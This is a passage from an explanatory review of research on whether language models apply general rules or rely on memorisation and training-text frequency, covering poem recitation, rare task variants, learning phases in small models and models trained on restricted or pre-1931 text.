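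The examples then began to affect accuracy. Increasing their number from 16 to 128 raised Gemma 4's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, and pairing the sentences with the wrong translations lowered it by 5.3 points with 128 examples. Qwen3.6 behaved similarly. The effects are modest, but they show that a model can have two ways of reaching an answer and rely on recall when it is available. A test on familiar material may therefore fail to reveal a more general ability.

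### Reciting poems and writing them

Famous poems make it especially easy to mistake recall for skill. A model that recites Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" will rhyme "day" with "May" even if it represents nothing about how either word sounds. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024) reports D'Souza and Mimno's finding that the best predictor of whether ChatGPT had memorised a poem was whether it appeared in the 1983 *Norton Anthology*, a standard textbook. Inclusion in the anthology probably reflects how often people have reprinted and quoted a poem, and each copy gives the model another chance to memorise it. *GhazalBench* (2026) extends this kind of test to Persian ghazals and treats access to known verse separately from composing new verse.

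A researcher could separate recitation from rhyming by changing the last word of a famous line. If "a summer's day" becomes "a summer's night", a model reciting the poem should still produce "May", while one following the rhyme should produce a word such as "bright".

*ByGPT5* (2022) measured how often language models copy verse from their training data. It counted a generated four-line stanza as a copy if its similarity to a training stanza exceeded 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Just over 3 per cent of the English stanzas from the medium-sized GPT-2 were copies. For the medium-sized ByGPT5, which reads text without a vocabulary of word pieces, the share was zero in English and 0.81 per cent in German. Larger models tended to copy more.

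Most of GPT-2's stanzas were therefore not copied whole. The test is weaker evidence about their rhymes, because a new stanza can still use a pair that is common in the training verse, such as "night" and "light". Testing whether the model learned a rule about sound requires rhyming pairs that are rare or absent in that verse, preferably with the rhyming sounds spelled differently.

### Common and rare answers

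If a model follows a rule exactly, it should do as well on rare cases as on common ones. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two large OpenAI models. They compared common tasks with variants that seem no more complicated but are much rarer in web text. These are GPT-4's results:

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Form an acronym from seven words | first letters: 76% | second letters: 3% |
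| Sort a list of words | alphabetical order: 80% | reverse order: 32% |
| Decode text with shifted letters | shift of 1: 82% | shift of 2: 2% |
| Apply a formula to a number | × 9/5, + 32: 33% | × 7/5, + 31: 0% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The letter shifts are perhaps the most striking case, because someone who can shift letters by one place and by three, as GPT-4 mostly could, can usually shift them by two as well. Sorting provides a control. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82 per cent of the time in ascending order and 80 per cent in descending order.

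The acronym result somewhat exaggerates the difference, because an answer counted only if all seven letters were right. If errors were independent, the two scores would correspond to about 96 and 61 per cent accuracy per letter. Probes of smaller models have also shown that second letters are harder to recover from a token than first letters. The gap could therefore come partly from what the model stores about spelling and partly from how rarely people form acronyms from second letters.

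A cleaner comparison keeps the task fixed and varies only how common the answer is. McCoy and colleagues chose words whose first letters spelled either a common word, such as "STOPPED", or a rare one, such as "GAMELIN". GPT-4 was right 76 per cent of the time for the most common answers and 67 per cent for the rarest. GPT-3.5 was right 39 per cent of the time for the most common and 18 per cent for the rarest.

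GPT-4 also counted more accurately when the answer was a common number. McCoy's team tested it on lists of 1 to 100 items. For lists of words, its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the frequency of the correct number in web text and 0.70 with the number's size. Small numbers are generally more common, so the team also compared common numbers with their much rarer neighbours on both sides, which kept the average size equal. Accuracy was much higher for the common numbers. In one example, GPT-4 counted 30 letters in a list of 29.

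Bayes' rule suggests how a model could have a counting procedure and still make this mistake. Let e be the evidence about the list that reaches the model's output. The odds between the two answers are

P(29 | e) / P(30 | e) = [P(e | 29) / P(e | 30)] × [P(29) / P(30)].

Suppose that 30 is ten times as common as 29 in ordinary text. If the evidence favours 29 by 3 to 1, the combined odds for 29 are 3 to 10, and the model writes 30. If the evidence favours 29 by 100 to 1, the combined odds are 10 to 1, and the model writes 29. On this account, the effect of frequency should shrink as the model gets better at the task. The acronym scores fit this account. GPT-3.5's odds of success were 2.9 times as high for the most common answers as for the rarest, while GPT-4's were only 1.6 times as high.

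The account also predicts which mistakes a model will make. When McCoy and colleagues encoded sentences containing one unlikely word, both models tended to decode it as a more likely one. For example, GPT-4 decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own".

### Later tests of frequency

Training a model to reason in writing reduces these effects but doesn't remove them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the tests on OpenAI's o1, which writes hidden steps before it answers. o1 formed acronyms from first letters 100 per cent of the time and from second letters 99.9 per cent of the time, but it used far more hidden tokens on the second letters. Its accuracy at decoding shifted text still ranged from 47 per cent for improbable sentences to 92 per cent for probable ones.

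Some of the scores were equal only because they had reached the top of the scale. When every word in a list began with "i", which made sorting harder, o1 again did better at alphabetical than reverse alphabetical order.

*Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that explicit step-by-step strategies help most with the rarer letter shifts, possibly because they prompt the model to return to the start of the alphabet after "z". The strategies did not always help. On a shift of ten, accuracy rose for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but fell for GPT-4o. The models could evidently carry out many of the steps, but did not reliably combine them for an unfamiliar shift without being given a strategy.

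Base models' grammatical preferences, by contrast, changed little when common words were replaced with rare ones. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, tested open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on pairs such as "this book" and "these book", using either common or very rare words. The test covered 67 types of contrast, with 1,000 pairs of each type at each level of rarity. The models gave much lower probabilities to sentences with rare words, but the base models' preference for the grammatical sentence fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points.

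The losses occurred mainly where the answer depended on knowledge about one word, such as whether a verb can take an object. Agreement between words, as in "these dealerships", held up and sometimes improved. A rule that depends only on a visible ending seems to transfer to rare words better than one that depends on facts about each word. Rare words should therefore cause fewer problems for copying initials than for rhyming, because a word's spelling may show its first letter but not its pronunciation. Nobody appears to have tested this in a small model.

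### When a common pattern displaces a rule

Rules and shortcuts can also replace each other during training. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained 163-million-parameter models with GPT-2's design on web text mixed with sentences that compare two countries' areas. Larger countries tend to appear more often in text, so a model can often answer correctly by naming the more familiar country. For each snapshot of a model during training, the researchers used a regression to test what best predicted its choice: how often it had seen each country, which country the prompt mentioned first, or the true areas.

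The models began by choosing the more familiar country. When comparisons made up 0.1 per cent of the training text, the models then tended to choose by position in the prompt, and after about 2,500 steps the true areas began to predict their choices. With 0.01 per cent, they never moved beyond choosing by position, and with 1 per cent they skipped that stage. When the researchers made all countries about equally common in the text, the preference for familiar countries became much weaker and the models learned the task sooner. With ordinary frequencies, even late in training, the models did better when the right answer was the more familiar country.

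The regression can't distinguish a comparison of two areas from a stored table of answers, because both would match the true values. But it does show that a partly trained model can get many answers right for the wrong reason. The same stages appeared in the same order in OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, though not every stage appeared in every model and task.

A small model can also learn a rule and then stop using it. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained an 11.5-million-parameter model on web text and tested it on prompts such as "Sue cried because", where the next word should be "she" rather than "he". By step 925, it predicted the right word on 94 per cent of new examples. By step 3,500, its score was near zero, although it still correctly predicted "he" after "Tom cried because". The training text hadn't changed, and the reversal wasn't visible in the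 loss.

Li and Sreedhar tracked the quantity

log p(she) − log p(he)

on prompts with a girl's name. It fell below zero within 100 steps of the drop in accuracy in both runs where they could measure it reliably. The model therefore seems to have lost the rule to the general preference for "he", which the text supports far more often. Models trained on simple children's stories, where girls' names and "she" often occur close together, kept the rule in all nine runs.

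Public Pythia snapshots show the same rise and fall. The rule appeared early in every model tested, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, then collapsed in the smaller ones. The collapse was largest in the smallest model and absent from 410 million parameters up. This loss is more specific than the forgetting of rare tasks that Huang and colleagues studied, because the model keeps the sentence pattern and changes only which word it predicts.

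To test the effect of frequency directly, Li and Sreedhar changed "an" to "a" before vowels at different rates in the children's stories. The table shows how often models trained on the edited stories chose "an" where standard English requires it.

| Share of "an" changed to "a" | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| 0% | 96% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 75% | 29% |
| 90% | 13% |
| 100% | 0% |

Scores on unrelated grammar tests hardly changed. The last row isn't a failure of learning, since "a" was always right in the edited text. The more informative middle rows suggest that the model combines competing evidence, and that it can learn a rule without following it reliably.

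But frequency can't be the only factor. Li and Sreedhar added examples of "she" after girls' names to the web text, at up to three times the density found in the stories, and the model still did not reliably recover the rule. It is still unclear what else the web text would need to contain.

### Longer inputs

Even a general procedure will eventually fail on long inputs if each step can go wrong. Such failures are therefore weak evidence of memorisation, although they are often taken as a sign of it. If errors at each step are independent and equally likely, accuracy declines gradually, and its logarithm falls linearly with the length of the task.

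Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, found a steeper decline in leading models. Their tasks included replacing letters in a string by a fixed rule and adding integers. Accuracy collapsed around a characteristic length, which differed between models and tasks, so errors can't have occurred independently and at a constant rate at each step. Hou and colleagues reproduced the collapse with a model in which errors accumulate, so a sharp limit alone doesn't mean that the network had stored a list of answers.

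The length at which a network starts to fail is more informative than the failure itself. Some of Chang and Bisk's small transformers failed as soon as a list was longer than any in their training, which suggests a procedure tied to the trained range. Llama 3.1 8B's internal representation of the character count also becomes irregular beyond about 150 characters. Within the range, such a network may still compute each answer from its input. Tests on longer inputs therefore show whether a procedure extends beyond that range, but not whether the network is using a procedure or recalling memorised text.

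### One mechanism for many cases

A model is unlikely to have memorised every case separately if there are enough of them. García-Carrasco's team built their test names from 381 nouns, which could form more than 55 million three-word combinations, and the same eight heads in GPT-2 Small copy the initials whichever nouns appear. Ablation can test whether one mechanism handles all the cases. If it does, removing it should impair them all, whereas removing a stored phrase should affect little else.

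Li and Sreedhar's pronoun rule passes a test of this kind. In the runs where the model kept the rule, one attention head in the last layer accounted for 75 to 90 per cent of the preference for "she", and removing that head eliminated the preference. In the runs where the model lost the rule, no single component implemented it.

A mechanism can work across many inputs without working across tasks. GPT-2's circuit for comparing years works in several kinds of sentence, but it also promotes later years when an earlier one would be correct. Planning circuits are also specific to their tasks, since the heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma 2 9B contribute little to answering questions.

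### Training on restricted text

All these tests are easier to interpret if researchers control the model's training text. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) filtered web text down to 88 billion tokens suitable for American pupils up to Grade 5 (about age 11). They trained a 5-billion-parameter model on it from scratch, and an otherwise identical model on unfiltered text.

On a test set of graded school texts, the filter removed everything above Grade 5, but also about 65 per cent of the suitable passages. The researchers also searched the filtered text for 126 technical phrases from later grades, such as "kinetic energy", and found them in only 0.09 per cent of passages. Roughly 9 per cent of the final training phase consisted of exercises and conversations that Google's Gemini had rewritten to fit the same limit, so the training data was not all ordinary text.

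LittleLearner correctly answered 34.0 per cent of newly generated mathematics problems up to Grade 5 and 6.0 per cent of those beyond it. With three worked examples in the prompt, it scored 36.8 and 5.9 per cent. Models with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters all scored near zero on Grade 8 problems. Reinforcement learning helped LittleLearner mostly with the easier material, even when the exercises included later grades. The same exercises considerably improved the unfiltered model on those later grades.

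Repeated attempts also did not reveal a hidden ability. With 1,024 tries at each Grade 8 problem, LittleLearner solved fewer than half as many problems as the unfiltered model according to the paper's main text, or about two-thirds as many according to its appendix. Additional tries had stopped helping long before the 1,024th.

When asked about concepts missing from its training text, the model made up answers from familiar material. It described Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics, as "a cat with two faces" and E = mc² as the name of a *Star Wars* character. Neither answer indicated any doubt. Next-word training rewards plausible continuations, and the training text contained no better ones.

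These failures mostly concern new concepts, so they don't show that the model lacked rules for what it had read. The problems up to Grade 5 were new too, and the model solved a third of them. But its skills were uneven in ways that a single general procedure wouldn't explain. It was better at dividing by two-digit numbers than by one-digit ones. On Grade 7 decimals, it did worse with bare sums than with word problems, while the unfiltered model did about equally well on both.

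Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, instead restricted the training text by date. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens published before 1931, which included no computer code. They showed it a few Python functions and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. All its correct programs were either a single line or a small change to an example. In one case, the example shifted letters forward by five places, and the model wrote the reverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

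Levine and colleagues suggest that this reflects an understanding of inverse functions. But in 100 attempts, a model that copied the example with small changes could also have found the right change by chance. Models trained on old text improved slowly with size but remained far behind those trained on modern text. Some later information had also got into the old training text, since the model knew some details of the Second World War.

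### Procedures, shortcuts, or something in between

One view is that these skills are general procedures, which models learn because they predict text better than any list of examples. The best evidence comes from inputs the model could not have memorised, such as the invented names used to test GPT-2, together with interventions that change the model's answer in the way the procedure would imply. The agreement rules that models still follow with rare words in FreqBLiMP are also consistent with this view. Failures on equally simple variants of a task count against it, especially if the model has everything the variant requires. For example, GPT-4's failure to shift letters by two places is hard to reconcile with a general procedure for shifting letters.

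Others see these skills as collections of narrow shortcuts. Much of the support comes from Michaelov and colleagues, who found that three simple statistics can account for nearly all the variation in models' word probabilities. They also cite work by Nguyen in which rules built from n-grams matched a model's top prediction for up to 68 to 79 per cent of tokens, depending on the text collection. That method picks the best rule for each token, so it isn't a fixed set of shortcuts that could replace the model. The training stages that Chan and colleagues found are more direct evidence of shortcuts. This view would be hard to defend if a skill carried over to unfamiliar inputs with no loss of accuracy and one intervention disabled it everywhere. Much of that evidence already exists for copying initials in three-word names, but only for words that the tokenizer splits conveniently.

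The remaining possibility is that the model follows a procedure, but the result competes with whatever text is usually likely to come next. This accounts for GPT-4's partial success with rare acronyms, its tendency to replace unlikely words with likely ones, and the graded effect of editing "a" and "an". It is also consistent with a small model learning a rule and later following a more common pattern instead, as happened in Pythia.

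This explanation can be made to fit any result, because anyone can credit a success to the procedure and blame a failure on frequency, so it has to predict the errors in advance. The model's wrong answers should usually be more common in its training text than the right ones, and clearer evidence in the prompt should reduce the bias towards common answers. OLMo 2 32B's unexplained tendency to give certain totals when it counts lists doesn't obviously fit these predictions.
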